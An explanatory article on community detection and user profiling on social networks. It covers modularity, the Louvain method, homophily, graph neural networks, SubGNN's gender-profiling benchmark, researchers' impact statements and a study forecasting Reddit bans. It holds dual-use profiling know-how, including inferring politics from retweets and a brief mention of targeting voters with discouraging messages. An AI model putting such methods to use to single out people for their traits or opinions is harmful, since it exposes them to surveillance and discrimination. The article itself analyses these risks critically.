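# Misuse of community detection and user profiling on social networks

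## How a social network reveals groups and their members

Community detection and user profiling are ways of drawing conclusions from the records social networks keep about their members. Community detection finds groups of people who have unusually many links among themselves. User profiling assembles or predicts an account holder's characteristics, such as age, language or political leaning. Platforms use both to recommend content, sell advertising and remove spam or organised harassment. Misuse usually means using the same methods to single people out for their opinions or to learn what they chose not to disclose.

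Analysts can often identify groups and their members without reading anything those people have written. Someone who never posts still follows accounts, accepts friend requests and joins groups, and the behaviour of the people they connect with helps show what those connections mean.

### Graphs, subgraphs and communities

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. On a social network the nodes are usually people or accounts. An edge can stand for a friendship, a follow, a reply, a retweet or a shared group, and whoever builds the graph decides which. Edges may have a direction (A can follow B without B following A) and a weight, such as the number of times one user retweeted another. The degree of a node is the number of edges that touch it.

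A subgraph is a subset of the nodes, with any edges among them. It need not be connected. Ten accounts that all posted the same slogan form a subgraph even if no two of them have ever interacted. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, distinguish a subgraph's internal edges, which run between its members, from its external edges, which tie the members to everyone else. An analyst can count both for any subgraph.

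"Community" is hard to define. In *20 years of network community detection*, Fortunato and Newman (2022) call the search for communities "not very well posed". Most researchers look for groups with more edges inside them than between them, but that still allows many definitions and as many algorithms.

"Community" also has another meaning online. A subreddit, one of the topic forums that make up Reddit, is a community because the platform defines it as one. It has a name and a page, and people choose to go there. A community that an algorithm detects has no name or page, and its members may not know that anyone has grouped them. The two kinds can overlap. *POISED* (Nilizadeh, Zand and colleagues, 2017), a study of spam on Twitter, examined 300 neighbourhoods of the network with 82,000 users in total and found that people in the same densely linked group tended to discuss the same few topics.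 It also points out that people who share an interest may belong to several groups that have no links to each other. An algorithm that uses only the links between users would place those people in separate communities.

### Finding groups by modularity

The most popular score for a division of a graph into groups is modularity, written Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed. It compares the edges inside the groups with the number that chance would put there:

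Q = sum over all groups c of [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

In this formula, m is the number of edges in the whole graph, L_c is the number of edges inside group c, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of the group's members. So L_c/m is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. Fortunato and Barthélemy explain in *Resolution limit in community detection* that the squared term is the share expected inside the group if edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. The term is squared because each edge has two ends. The graph's m edges have 2m ends, and d_c of these belong to the group, so a random edge has both ends in the group with a probability of about (d_c/2m)². Without this correction, a set of very popular accounts would look like a close circle merely because popular accounts have many links.

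For example, six people might form two triangles of friends, with one friendship linking the triangles. This network has seven edges, so m = 7. Each triangle has three internal edges, so L_c = 3. Two of its members have two friends each and the member with the outside friend has three, so d_c = 7. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, for a total of Q ≈ 0.357. The documentation for the *modularity* function in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, uses the same example and gives the same value. Other divisions score lower. Putting everyone in one group gives Q = 0, and moving one of the two people who link the triangles into the other group gives Q ≈ 0.122.

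Nobody can check every possible division of a real network, because the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The Louvain method checks only some of them. It starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. It then treats each resulting group as a single node and repeats the process until Q stops rising. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced the method in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* and used it to divide a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes.

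They also ran the algorithm on the records of a Belgian mobile phone company with 2.6 million customers, where the edges stood for calls over six months. The company had each customer's language on file, but the algorithm used only the calls. It found 36 groups with more than 10,000 members each, and in all but one of them over 85% of the members spoke the same language. More than 60% of the German speakers were in a single group. Anyone who knew a group's main language could thus usually have guessed a member's language correctly. The language records supported these groupings, although a high Q does not prove that a group means anything to its members.

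### Why links give people away

The Belgian result arises because people mostly phone those who speak their language. Homophily is the tendency of linked people to resemble each other. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of a century of research, divides it into two kinds. Baseline homophily comes from who is available. In a town where nine residents in ten are Catholic, most of a Catholic's friends will be Catholic even if nobody cares about religion. Inbreeding homophily is any resemblance beyond that. In one national survey of Americans, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would have produced.

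A profiler learns something new from a person's friends only when there is inbreeding homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people more often than the makeup of the population would produce by chance. In a mostly Catholic town, "Catholic" is a good guess about any resident, even without a list of their friends.

Opinions also clustered in the networks that Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) studied in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*. They estimated users' opinions from the sentiment of their posts or from the links they shared, then compared each user's real contacts with those the user would have in a shuffled network where everyone kept the same number of connections. Among people replying to each other in a US politics subreddit, and in Twitter conversations about Covid-19, the contacts' opinions spanned a narrower range than in the shuffled networks,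 by about 0.6 standard deviations. The clustering was stronger in Twitter follow networks around topics such as abortion and gun control. A plausible reason is that people may reply to opponents to argue but are less likely to follow them for years. However, the follow data also covered the most polarised topics, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the type of connection.

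### One round of message passing

A graph neural network is a model that uses such patterns. It gives each node a numerical representation and repeatedly updates it by combining it with those of the node's neighbours, a procedure called message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gave this procedure a general form in order to predict the properties of molecules. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) breaks it into three steps. For each node, the model gathers the neighbours' representations, aggregates them (by adding them up, for example), and uses the result to update the node's own.

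Suppose Anna is friends with Ben, and Ben with Carla, but Anna and Carla don't know each other. Anna has declared her support for a party and starts with a score of 1. Ben and Carla have disclosed nothing about their politics and start with 0. In each round, everyone's new score is halfway between their old score and the average of their friends' old scores. In the first round, Ben's friends average 0.5, so his score rises to 0.25. Anna's only friend has a 0, so her score drops to 0.5, and Carla's stays at 0. In the second round, Carla's score rises to 0.125 because Ben's was 0.25, so Anna's declaration has affected the score of someone she doesn't know.

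A working model gives each node a long list of numbers instead of one score. It also learns from labelled examples how to combine them, whereas the toy rule uses a fixed half-and-half mixture.

Researchers sometimes do a single averaging step by hand. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) examined what Twitter showed to audit accounts around the 2022 US midterm elections. The study scored each account by the average partisanship of the accounts it followed, from −1 for entirely left-leaning to 1 for entirely right-leaning, and gave a partisan label to those scoring at least 0.5 from zero. The labels did not take into account what the accounts themselves had posted.

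### Labelling a person, finding a group, labelling a group

Predicting a trait of each account from a platform's follow graph is called node classification. In the standard example, a karate club split after a feud, and the task is to predict which members sided with the instructor and which with the administrator, using a record of who spent time together outside the club. Finding what groups exist in a network is called community detection, and it needs no labels.

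An analyst may also start with a known group, such as the regular posters of one subreddit, and want to label the group as a whole. This task is called subgraph classification, and *Subgraph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a model for it named SubGNN. Ordinary graph neural networks do badly at this task. According to *Stochastic Subgraph Neighborhood Pooling for Subgraph Classification* (2023), models designed to label whole graphs ignore how a subgraph is connected to the larger graph around it. For example, two forums could have the same internal pattern of replies, while only one has members who are also active in forums that the platform has since banned.

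Node and subgraph classification require labelled examples, and the model learns the labeller's rule. A group might be labelled "toxic" because the platform banned it, users complained about it, or software counted its swear words. The group's label does not necessarily apply to each member, since some may have joined to object.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 10,000 accounts, 100 of which take part in organised harassment, and a classifier flags accounts for review.

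| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other accounts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of the whole population that are true cases, is 1%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, 80 out of 575, or about 14%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 0.24. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

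The classifier wrongly flags only 5% of innocent accounts, but about six in seven of the flagged accounts are innocent because there are 99 innocent accounts for every harasser. If half the accounts on the platform were harassers, the same error rates would mean that 94% of the flagged accounts were harassers. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because this classifier correctly classifies about 95% of all accounts, while one that never flagged anybody would correctly classify about 99%.

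Most classifiers give each account a score, and a person then picks the cut-off above which to flag an account. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank accounts, without using a particular cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen account with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen account without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on how common the trait is, so when the trait is rare, a model with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

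### The same pipeline with another label

A method is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The methods above fit into a four-step pipeline: collecting links, forming groups, attaching labels, and acting on the results.

To study the 2020 US presidential election, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, collected about 543 million retweets and quote tweets. They drew graphs of who retweeted whom and used the Louvain method to find groups among the best-connected users. Then they scored users from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right) by the news outlets behind their retweets. In each of four periods between March and December 2020, the largest group averaged close to −1 and the second largest between 1.4 and 1.8. More than nine in ten members of both groups had a score. The groups and labels are less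 independent than in the Belgian phone data, because both were based on the same retweets. Still, the procedure sorted tens of thousands of accounts by politics without surveying any users.

Li and his co-authors used the result in published research on polarisation. Without altering the formula for Q, a campaign with the same list of accounts could send one group advertisements and the other group messages meant to keep its members from voting, and a government could open files on the best-connected members of whichever group opposed it.

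*Exploring Heterophily in Graph-level Tasks* (2025) describes a rule that averages a feature over the nodes of a graph and compares the result with a threshold. Chemists can use the rule to classify a molecule as polar, and social network analysts can use it to label an online community "young adult" if more than 70% of its users fall in a certain age group. If analysts used religion instead of age, the rule would produce a list of religious communities.

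The same method may be less accurate when it is used for a different purpose. Nilizadeh and colleagues built a spam detector that finds groups in Twitter's social graph, works out what each group talks about, and learns which groups normally pass on the same messages. It flags messages that spread in some other way, with 91% precision and 93% recall. Someone could retrain it to flag criticism of the government instead of spam, but it might perform badly. The method relies on spam reaching people who have no interest in it, whereas political criticism tends to travel among interested people.

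Community detection helps platforms target advertising, but it can also expose a user's ties to a political or religious organisation, as Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei (2024) observe in *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*. Their remedy is community hiding, which changes a few links so that the algorithm no longer places the user in the group. They acknowledge that such techniques could shelter people who are breaking the law as well as people with good reason to fear being watched.

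## A method for classifying subgraphs and its authors' warning

Emily Alsentzer, Samuel Finlayson, Michelle Li and Marinka Zitnik, of Harvard and MIT, developed SubGNN with rare diseases in mind. A patient's symptoms are a small group of nodes in a large medical graph, and a doctor wants to know which category of disease fits the whole group. In *Subgraph Neural Networks*, they also suggested using such models to predict toxic behaviour on social media and warned that this ability could be used for political abuse. They also tested the model on user profiling, so readers can compare the warning with how well the method performed.

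### What averaging and isolation leave out

If a model has already given every account a list of numbers, the simplest way to represent a group is to average its members' lists. An analyst can then train an ordinary classifier on the averages. However, averaging hides differences among members. A forum where half the members score 1 on some political scale and half score −1 averages 0, and so does a forum where nobody cares about politics. The average also leaves out who is linked to whom, except for what each account's own numbers already reflect.

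Another shortcut is to run a graph neural network on the group alone, which ignores its links to the rest of the graph.

Alsentzer and colleagues built artificial graphs that show how much these shortcuts lose. They scored each method by micro-F1, which pools right and wrong answers across all classes. When every group has one label, micro-F1 is the share of groups that the method labels correctly.

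One test involved sorting groups into low, medium and high by how heavily they were linked to the rest of the graph. Within every group, nearly every member was linked to all the others, so the groups' internal links looked alike. A graph neural network given each group in isolation scored 0.329, about what guessing among three equally common classes would give. Averaging scored 0.358 and SubGNN 0.629. In another test, the groups differed in how densely their own members were linked. Each isolated group therefore contained all the information needed, and the same network scored 0.803, compared with 0.429 for averaging and 0.919 for SubGNN.

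### Anchor patches and their messages

SubGNN first splits a group into its connected components, the pieces within which members can reach one another through links inside the group. It then samples anchor patches, which are single nodes or small subgraphs that serve as reference points. Each patch sends each component a message:

message = γ(S_c, A) × a

S_c is the component, A is the anchor patch, and a is the list of numbers that represents the patch. The function γ measures how similar or close the component and the patch are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch's numbers are passed on almost in full when γ is near 1 and contribute almost nothing when it is near 0.

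When the model measures closeness, γ = 1/(d + 1), where d is the average length of the shortest path between the component and the patch. Suppose one patch is two steps away and has the representation (0.6, 0.3). Its γ is 1/3, so it sends (0.2, 0.1). A second patch, one step away, has the representation (0.2, 0.8) and a γ of 1/2, so it sends (0.1, 0.4). The messages add up to (0.3, 0.5).

The model joins this sum to the component's previous representation, multiplies the result by weights learned from labelled examples, and applies a nonlinear function to produce the component's new representation. The next layer repeats the process. After the last layer, the model adds up the representations of all the components, and a classifier uses the total to label the group.

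A sum does not record which patch sent which message, and this information is needed to determine location. For example, someone who knows only that a house's distances to three landmarks add up to ten kilometres cannot locate it. For position and structure, SubGNN therefore also keeps the messages in a table with one row per patch and builds its output from the table.

### Position, neighbourhood and structure

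The model runs this procedure in three separate channels, each of which looks both inside the group and across its border.

The position channel uses single nodes as patches. Some are landmarks that every group shares, so the model can detect whether two groups are in the same region of the graph. Others come from the group itself and show how far apart its pieces are.

The neighbourhood channel samples nodes from inside each component and from within a step or two of it, so it captures who the members are and who surrounds them. On a social network, it would register contact with the users of a banned forum.

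The structure channel compares shapes. It samples patches by random walks that can favour triangles, then lists in order how many links each node has in the patch and in the component. The closer the two lists match, the higher γ is. Two groups, each with one hub and many followers, can therefore look alike even if they are at opposite ends of the graph.

Using all the channels at once often worked worse than using only the right one. In the test of links to the outside, the structure channel alone scored 0.629, while all the channels together scored 0.458. In a test of whether a group had one component or several, the position channel alone scored 0.958, while all the channels together scored 0.726. Alsentzer and colleagues used the single-channel scores to compare SubGNN with other methods in these two tests. Someone who applied SubGNN to a new label would have to know, or find out by trial,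 what kind of information the label depends on.

Network size is a more practical obstacle. The memory needed for the shortest-path calculation grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Models and Benchmarks for Representation Learning of Partially Observed Subgraphs* (2022) left SubGNN out of the comparison on one dataset because it would have needed more than a terabyte of memory. A platform with 100 million accounts has about 10 quadrillion ordered pairs of accounts, so nobody could run the original method on all of it without approximations.

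### Guessing gender from workouts

Three of the four real-world datasets that came with SubGNN concern proteins and rare diseases. The fourth, EM-USER, comes from Endomondo, a social fitness network where people logged their exercise. Alsentzer and colleagues describe it as a user profiling task.

The graph has 57,333 nodes, each of which is a workout, and 4,573,417 edges, which join workouts that several users have in common. Each of the 324 users is a subgraph made up of the workouts in that user's history, and the label is the user's gender. The average user has 155 workouts, which fall into 52 separate components. A tool for labelling groups can therefore be used to profile individuals when each group is one person's records.

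The table gives mean scores over ten runs, with standard deviations. GIN and GraphSAINT are two ways of training the node representations that SubGNN starts from.

| Method on EM-USER | Micro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SubGNN with GIN | 0.814 ± 0.046 | 0.911 ± 0.042 |
| SubGNN with GraphSAINT | 0.816 ± 0.040 | 0.947 ± 0.009 |
| Node averaging | 0.808 ± 0.138 | 0.896 ± 0.143 |
| Sub2Vec Structure | 0.859 ± 0.014 | 0.936 ± 0.008 |
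| Graph neural network on the isolated subgraph | 0.561 ± 0.059 | 0.525 ± 0.065 |

Simpler methods profiled these users about as well as SubGNN did. The test group is about 15% of the users, or about 49 people, so classifying one more person correctly raises the score by 0.02. The gap between SubGNN and node averaging is smaller than that. However, the results of node averaging varied about three times as much from run to run.

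Sub2Vec, a method from 2018, scored even higher on micro-F1. It takes random walks inside each subgraph and processes them with a technique designed for paragraphs of text. Alsentzer and colleagues note that Sub2Vec had a lower AUC than SubGNN, but this is true only for the GraphSAINT version of SubGNN. The GIN version scored lower than Sub2Vec on both measures.

SubGNN's advantage was in biomedicine. It scored 0.599 at predicting the function of a group of proteins, compared with 0.398 for the best alternative, and it also led on both disease datasets. Keeping SubGNN secret would have protected hardly anyone in EM-USER, because a profiler needed only the workout histories, a couple of hundred users whose gender was known, and existing software.

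### Later scores on the same data

EM-USER became a standard test for new models, and scores on it rose. GLASS, a 2022 model that marks each node as inside or outside the subgraph before passing messages, reached 0.888. *Stochastic Subgraph Neighborhood Pooling for Subgraph Classification* matched that score in 2023 with SSNP, a model that summarises the subgraph and a random sample of its surroundings separately, then joins the two summaries. One version of SSNP scored 0.906 over five runs in a smaller comparison of sampling strategies.

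Kim and Oh (2022), in *Translating Subgraphs to Nodes Makes Simple GNNs Strong and Efficient*, instead collapsed each user's workouts into a single node and linked users according to the number of edges between their workouts. This shrank the EM-USER graph from 57,333 nodes to about 320, and from 4.6 million edges to about 3,000. Their best model scored 0.890 in the 2024 version of the paper, which is statistically indistinguishable from GLASS's score. Across the four real-world datasets, their best models handled 183 to 711 times as many subgraphs as GLASS in the same training time. For someone trying to profile users, the reduction in computation matters more than a small difference in score.

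Homophily explains little of this accuracy. In the graph of users that Kim and Oh built, only 51% of links joined people of the same gender, about what chance would produce if men and women were equally common. Knowing the genders of a user's contacts therefore barely helps predict the user's own. The accuracy must come mostly from the workout histories and from patterns more complex than similarity between linked users.

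The scores are not strictly comparable. *Stochastic Subgraph Neighborhood Pooling for Subgraph Classification* describes a training set of 80% of the users, where other papers use 70%, and lists Sub2Vec at 0.779 instead of 0.859, so SubGNN appears to beat the older method. Results for an ordinary graph neural network on isolated subgraphs vary even more, from 0.561 in the original paper to 0.845 in the comparison by Kim and Oh. The higher figure exceeds SubGNN's score. Better starting representations and more careful tuning probably account for much of the difference, which would mean that the simple methods were stronger than the first results suggested.

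Other researchers have made the task harder and closer to real profiling. *Position-Aware Subgraph Neural Networks with Data-Efficient Learning* (2022) used a tenth of the usual training set, or about 23 labelled users. *Models and Benchmarks for Representation Learning of Partially Observed Subgraphs* tested gender prediction from eight workouts instead of a full history. Someone profiling strangers would often have few known cases to learn from and only a fragment of each person's record.

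### The warning

The warning comes after the conclusion of the SubGNN paper, under the heading "Broader Impact". Alsentzer and colleagues begin with the benefits, chiefly diagnosing rare diseases and developing drugs. They also list predicting toxic behaviour on social media as a positive use.

They then return to that use and describe its benefit as "inextricably tied" to the capacity to turn "these same networks" to "malicious political and social purposes". "Networks" could mean the neural networks or the social networks they analyse. Either way, they are warning that the method is dual-use. They add that "high-resolution user profiling" could cause a second class of harm. They also say bias can enter at every stage of a model's development. They do not describe how anyone would commit these abuses, who might be tempted to, or how accurate a model would have to be to be dangerous.

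They write that they released the disease and bioinformatics datasets in large part to "steer the community towards beneficial rather than malicious applications", and they call for vigilance from researchers and other experts.

None of the paper's experiments includes a toxic community. Four of the eight datasets are artificial, three are biomedical, and the last is EM-USER. The experiments therefore don't show how well SubGNN would recognise a toxic community. Recognising one is also a different task from forecasting, for example, which forums Reddit will ban. The paper does provide both evidence and a dataset on profiling. However, the researchers don't mention EM-USER in the passage about steering the field, although they released it with the other datasets.

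There is a reasonable defence for releasing EM-USER. Gender is a milder label than religion or political opinion, the records came from an earlier study of fitness recommendations, and Sub2Vec's score shows that the capability was not new. But the idea of steering a field through its datasets assumes that researchers improve whatever they can conveniently measure, and the later scores support this for EM-USER as much as for the disease data. Once the benchmark was available, several teams got better at inferring a personal trait from people's activity records, and most reported it as one column in a table of results.

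Later papers reused the data more than they repeated the warning. *Stochastic Subgraph Neighborhood Pooling for Subgraph Classification* puts finding toxic or violence-inciting communities first in its list of applications and does not discuss misuse. In their impact statement, Kim and Oh found it "difficult to expect direct societal consequences". They caution that their technique could amplify bias in tasks involving sensitive attributes, but they regard their own tasks, which include predicting gender on EM-USER, as unrelated to that concern.

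### From impact statements to checklists

Alsentzer and colleagues had to include a statement of broader impact because NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published their paper, required one with every submission in 2020. In later years, authors answered a checklist instead, which reminds them to consider social harms but allows very brief answers.

In *Generating the Graph Gestalt*, Zahirnia, Sakhuja and colleagues (2021) present a model that generates realistic graphs. In an early checklist accompanying the paper, they answered yes to whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts and pointed to a full paragraph, which is more concrete than the SubGNN warning. They write there that network analysis could increase control over the people in a network, encourage privacy violations in targeted recommendations, and identify users through their social links. They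 propose stronger privacy protection when data is collected.

Zahirnia and colleagues also argue that their work mainly supports beneficial uses, because it helps people understand the overall structure of networks rather than target individuals. This is harder to accept given their introduction, where their example of node classification is predicting a user's political affiliation from the user's friendships and those friends' affiliations. They also report that their method improved node classification in most of their tests.

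*A Flexible, Equivariant Framework for Subgraph GNNs* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the instructions for the NeurIPS checklist, which by 2024 had grown to many pages of questions and guidance. The conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but generally not for answering "No" or "NA" (not applicable). Each answer needs a justification of one or two sentences. Under the guidance on broader impacts, which lists surveillance as an example of harm, authors should point out any "direct path" to negative applications. They should also consider cases where the technology works as intended, where it gives wrong results, and where somebody misuses it. The conference still expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application.

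Bar-Shalom and colleagues work on "subgraph GNNs", which, unlike SubGNN, break one graph into many subgraphs to label the whole graph or its nodes. They answered "NA" on broader impacts, explaining that their models do not generate fake content and cannot handle graphs as large as online social networks. This describes their experiments fairly, but it may not last as an assessment of risk, since they aim to make such models more efficient and a profiler may be interested in a few hundred people rather than a whole platform.

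*Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (Salehi and Giannacopoulos, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, shows how brief an acceptable answer can be. It improves a neural network that finds communities by maximising modularity, and the first application it mentions is community detection in social networks. Its whole discussion of social impact is one sentence, which says that better clustering can aid discovery in scientific networks but could facilitate surveillance or profiling on social graphs.

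They answered "NA" to the question about safeguards, explaining that their code trains only on public graphs and includes no pretrained model with dual-use risk. The answer fits the question, which concerns the release of high-risk models and data, such as image generators or scraped datasets, but it does not address the risk they had just named. Anyone who wanted to use their method for surveillance could train a model on their own social graph using only the published code.

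Other answers on the same form suggest haste. Salehi and Giannacopoulos describe their data as public, consented academic records in one answer, but write in another that the study uses only machine-generated data. Two of their five datasets are networks of real researchers, more than 52,000 in total, linked by the papers they wrote together.

### What a statement can do

Supporters of impact statements can point out that they take little effort and draw on the people who understand a method best. Alsentzer and her colleagues identified both political misuse and profiling when research on subgraph classification was just beginning, and reviewers, journalists and regulators can compare later work with that record. By their own account, concern about misuse also influenced which datasets they released. Impact statements could have other effects that no published paper would show, such as a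 researcher dropping a project or withholding a dataset after being asked about possible harms.

However, authors usually fill in the form after finishing the work, when they want to publish it. They have little reason to dwell on the harms, and the rules given in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' paper allow them to answer that the question does not apply. Nothing they write binds the people who download the code. A statement can even make a release look more responsible than it is, because the authors have acknowledged the danger without reducing it. These papers show that a researcher can meet the requirement without changing the method, the data or the terms of release, but they are too few to show how the thousands of other authors at the conference behaved.

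The statements would be more useful if they drew on the papers' own results. Alsentzer and colleagues could have used the EM-USER scores to tell readers that older methods already inferred gender about as well as theirs, given enough workout histories and a couple of hundred labelled users. That would have directed attention to whoever holds the histories. Zahirnia and colleagues came closest to this when they called for protection during data collection, which is a job for platforms and lawmakers more than for researchers who work on graph models.

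## Predicting which Reddit communities will be banned

Alsentzer and colleagues suggested predicting toxic behaviour on social media but did not try it. Habib, Musa and colleagues (2022) tried a similar task in *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?*, testing whether software could pick out the subreddits that Reddit would later ban. This is subgraph classification, though they used simpler models than a graph neural network.

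Volunteers moderate each subreddit and have no power outside it. Reddit's paid administrators enforce the site-wide rules. They can ban a subreddit, which closes it, or quarantine it, which removes it from search results and shows visitors a warning screen. The administrators rely on users' reports and work largely by hand, on a site that had more than 138,000 active subreddits. Habib and colleagues argue that administrators therefore tend to act only after a subreddit has caused serious harm, and that warning them earlier would allow milder measures.

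### The data and the features

The positive cases were 264 subreddits that Reddit banned or quarantined between 2015 and 2020. Reddit does not announce most of these decisions, so the researchers looked for ban notices on the pages of subreddits that had gone quiet and found quarantined subreddits in a list compiled by users. The negative cases were the 3,000 most active subreddits that had been neither banned nor quarantined. A positive label means only that the administrators acted, for whatever reason, and Reddit banned r/soccerstreams, for example, for piracy.

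The researchers cut each subreddit's life into four equal quarters and calculated features for each.

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Community | Posts, comments, active users, votes |
| Moderators | Number, arrivals and departures, posts removed |
| Users | Months of activity, comments from deleted accounts |
| Structure | Subreddits with shared members, members once active in banned subreddits |
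| Mentions | References in other subreddits and in the news, and how many were negative |
| Language | 93 measures of word choice, toxic comments, similarity to the vocabulary of banned subreddits |

A forecasting test is unfair if the features contain information from after the forecast, a problem known as leakage. To prevent this, Habib and colleagues counted ties only to subreddits that Reddit had banned before the end of the quarter in question, and used only words that had appeared by then.

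Dividing each subreddit's life into quarters may still reveal whether it was banned. A banned subreddit's life ends at the ban, while an active one's ends with the data in April 2020, so finding the end of a banned subreddit's first quarter requires knowing the date of the ban. Banned subreddits will also tend to have shorter quarters, which could affect features such as users' months of activity.

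### High scores on the easy class

The researchers kept a fifth of the subreddits for testing, about 53 sanctioned and 600 active ones. They compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Sanctioned subreddits were scarce, so the researchers added artificial ones to the training data but not the test data. The table gives the results as percentages.

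| Data used | Forest: AUC | Forest: F1, active | Forest: F1, sanctioned | Regression: F1, sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 93 | 97 | 68 | 59 |
| First half | 95 | 98 | 78 | 60 |
| First three quarters | 96 | 99 | 84 | 65 |
| Whole life | 97 | 99 | 88 | 70 |

After the first quarter, the random forest has an AUC of 93% and an F1 of 97% on active subreddits, but only 68% on those later sanctioned, which it is meant to find. The 97% is a small improvement, since a program that called every subreddit active would score 96% on that class. The 68% is the relevant figure for early warning, because the 88% in the last row uses data right up to the sanction, when a forecast is no longer useful.

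### A simulated deployment

Habib and colleagues also simulated how Reddit might use the model. They trained a random forest on data from January to June 2018, applied it to July's activity alone, and repeated this every month until April 2020. Whenever Reddit acted against a subreddit that the model had missed, they added that subreddit to the training data. This test does not depend on quarters, so it avoids the problem with the date of the ban.

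The model correctly flagged 106 subreddits, on average 9.3 months before Reddit acted against them. It also flagged 43 that Reddit had not acted against and missed 26 that Reddit had. Its precision was therefore about 71% (106 of 149) and its recall about 80% (106 of 132).

Many of the 26 were eating disorder forums, such as r/proED, that Reddit banned together under a rule against encouraging self-harm. Reddit had never acted against such forums before, so the model had no examples to learn from. Once it had some, it correctly predicted the quarantine of r/thinspocommunity. The model can predict enforcement of a rule only after administrators have started enforcing it.

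Some of the 43 flags that Reddit did not act on may have been early rather than wrong, since the simulation stopped two months before Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits in a single operation. Others may be for forums that the administrators tolerated. The 43 flagged forums include r/KotakuInAction, r/metacanada and r/MensRights, and Habib and colleagues cite many reports of racism and misogyny in the forums they name.

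An earlier version of the study, by Habib, Musa and colleagues (2019), classed two of these forums, r/KotakuInAction and r/metacanada, as "hateful". *To Act or React?* sorted subreddits into three classes: 38 that Reddit had banned or quarantined, 118 "hateful" ones that Reddit had left alone, and a sample of ordinary active ones. The hateful class came mostly from complaints by Reddit users. The 2022 version counts the same two forums as false positives because it judges predictions only against the administrators' decisions.

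The complaints do not prove the model right either, because negative mentions were among its features. To settle whether it was right, readers would have to judge the 43 forums without knowing that the model had picked them.

### From 3,000 communities to 138,000

About 8% of the subreddits in the study were positive cases. Across all of Reddit the share would be much smaller, which would lower precision. Suppose a platform has 138,000 communities, 264 of them are positive cases, and a model flags 80% of these and 1% of the rest. It would produce about 211 correct flags and 1,377 wrong ones, for a precision of 13%.

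An error rate of 1% is a reasonable assumption, since the 43 disputed flags in the simulation amount to about 1.4% of the 3,000 active subreddits. Precision depends more on the number of true cases. If there were 2,000, about as many as Reddit banned in June 2020, the same rates would give 1,600 correct flags and 1,360 wrong ones, raising precision to 54%.

Even with 13% precision, the model could help administrators who read each forum before deciding whether to ban it, because they would check about 1,600 forums instead of 138,000. A platform that automatically closed every flagged forum would close six or seven wrongly flagged forums for each correctly flagged one.

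### Judging a forum by its members' past

The number of users who had once been active in banned communities was the strongest predictor, ranking first in the random forest. In the logistic regression, a one-unit increase raised the odds of a sanction by about 38%, compared with about 22% for the measure of toxic comments. In the 2019 version, ties to banned and hateful subreddits were also the best predictors of a forum's class.

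When people lose one forum, they often move to another and continue there. In late 2015, for example, many users of r/european, an extremist subreddit that Reddit later banned, moved to r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

But a forum has little control over who joins it, and newcomers raise its score even if they behave well. The 2019 model consistently misclassified r/inceltears as banned. That subreddit mocks incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Reddit had banned some incel forums, and people who mock a forum often read and post in it too, which may explain the error.

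Bans can also affect later predictions. When a subreddit is banned, its users have a banned subreddit in their history, which raises the risk scores of the subreddits they join next. If administrators ban subreddits based on those scores, they create more such users. Opponents of a subreddit could exploit this by sending users of banned subreddits to post there.

Habib and colleagues conclude that measures aimed at the users of banned communities might work better than measures aimed at the communities themselves. Predictions about a forum would then be used to judge its members. *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) goes further, with a model that predicts how toxic a given user will be in a given subreddit, even one where the user has never posted. The paper tests the model on conversations about Covid-19.

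### Whoever controls the bans controls the lesson

The model learns from the administrators' past decisions, which change over time. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, old articles about gun sales on Reddit began to circulate again. Reddit prohibited trade in certain goods and banned r/GunDeals and r/GunsForSale, as Habib and colleagues recount in the 2019 version. In the model's training data, r/GunDeals would have been labelled an ordinary forum in February 2018 and a banned one in April, even if its members had not changed their behaviour.

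Media pressure also influences which subreddits get banned. *Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2021) counted 535 subreddits that Reddit banned or quarantined between January 2015 and April 2020, of which only 120 had broken the rule against hate and harassment. The study matched each of these 120 with an about equally toxic subreddit that Reddit had left alone. In both groups, 24% of posts and comments were toxic according to Perspective, a Google tool with its own biases. The sanctioned subreddits had received 463 negative mentions in the news before Reddit acted, compared with 31 for the others. They also scored about three times as high on a measure of media pressure based on the share of coverage that was negative.

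Habib and Nithyanand then tested whether toxicity led to sanctions directly or through the reactions it provoked. Once they accounted for both media pressure and negative comments elsewhere on Reddit, toxicity no longer had a significant direct effect. They conclude that Reddit acted on toxic forums in response to pressure.

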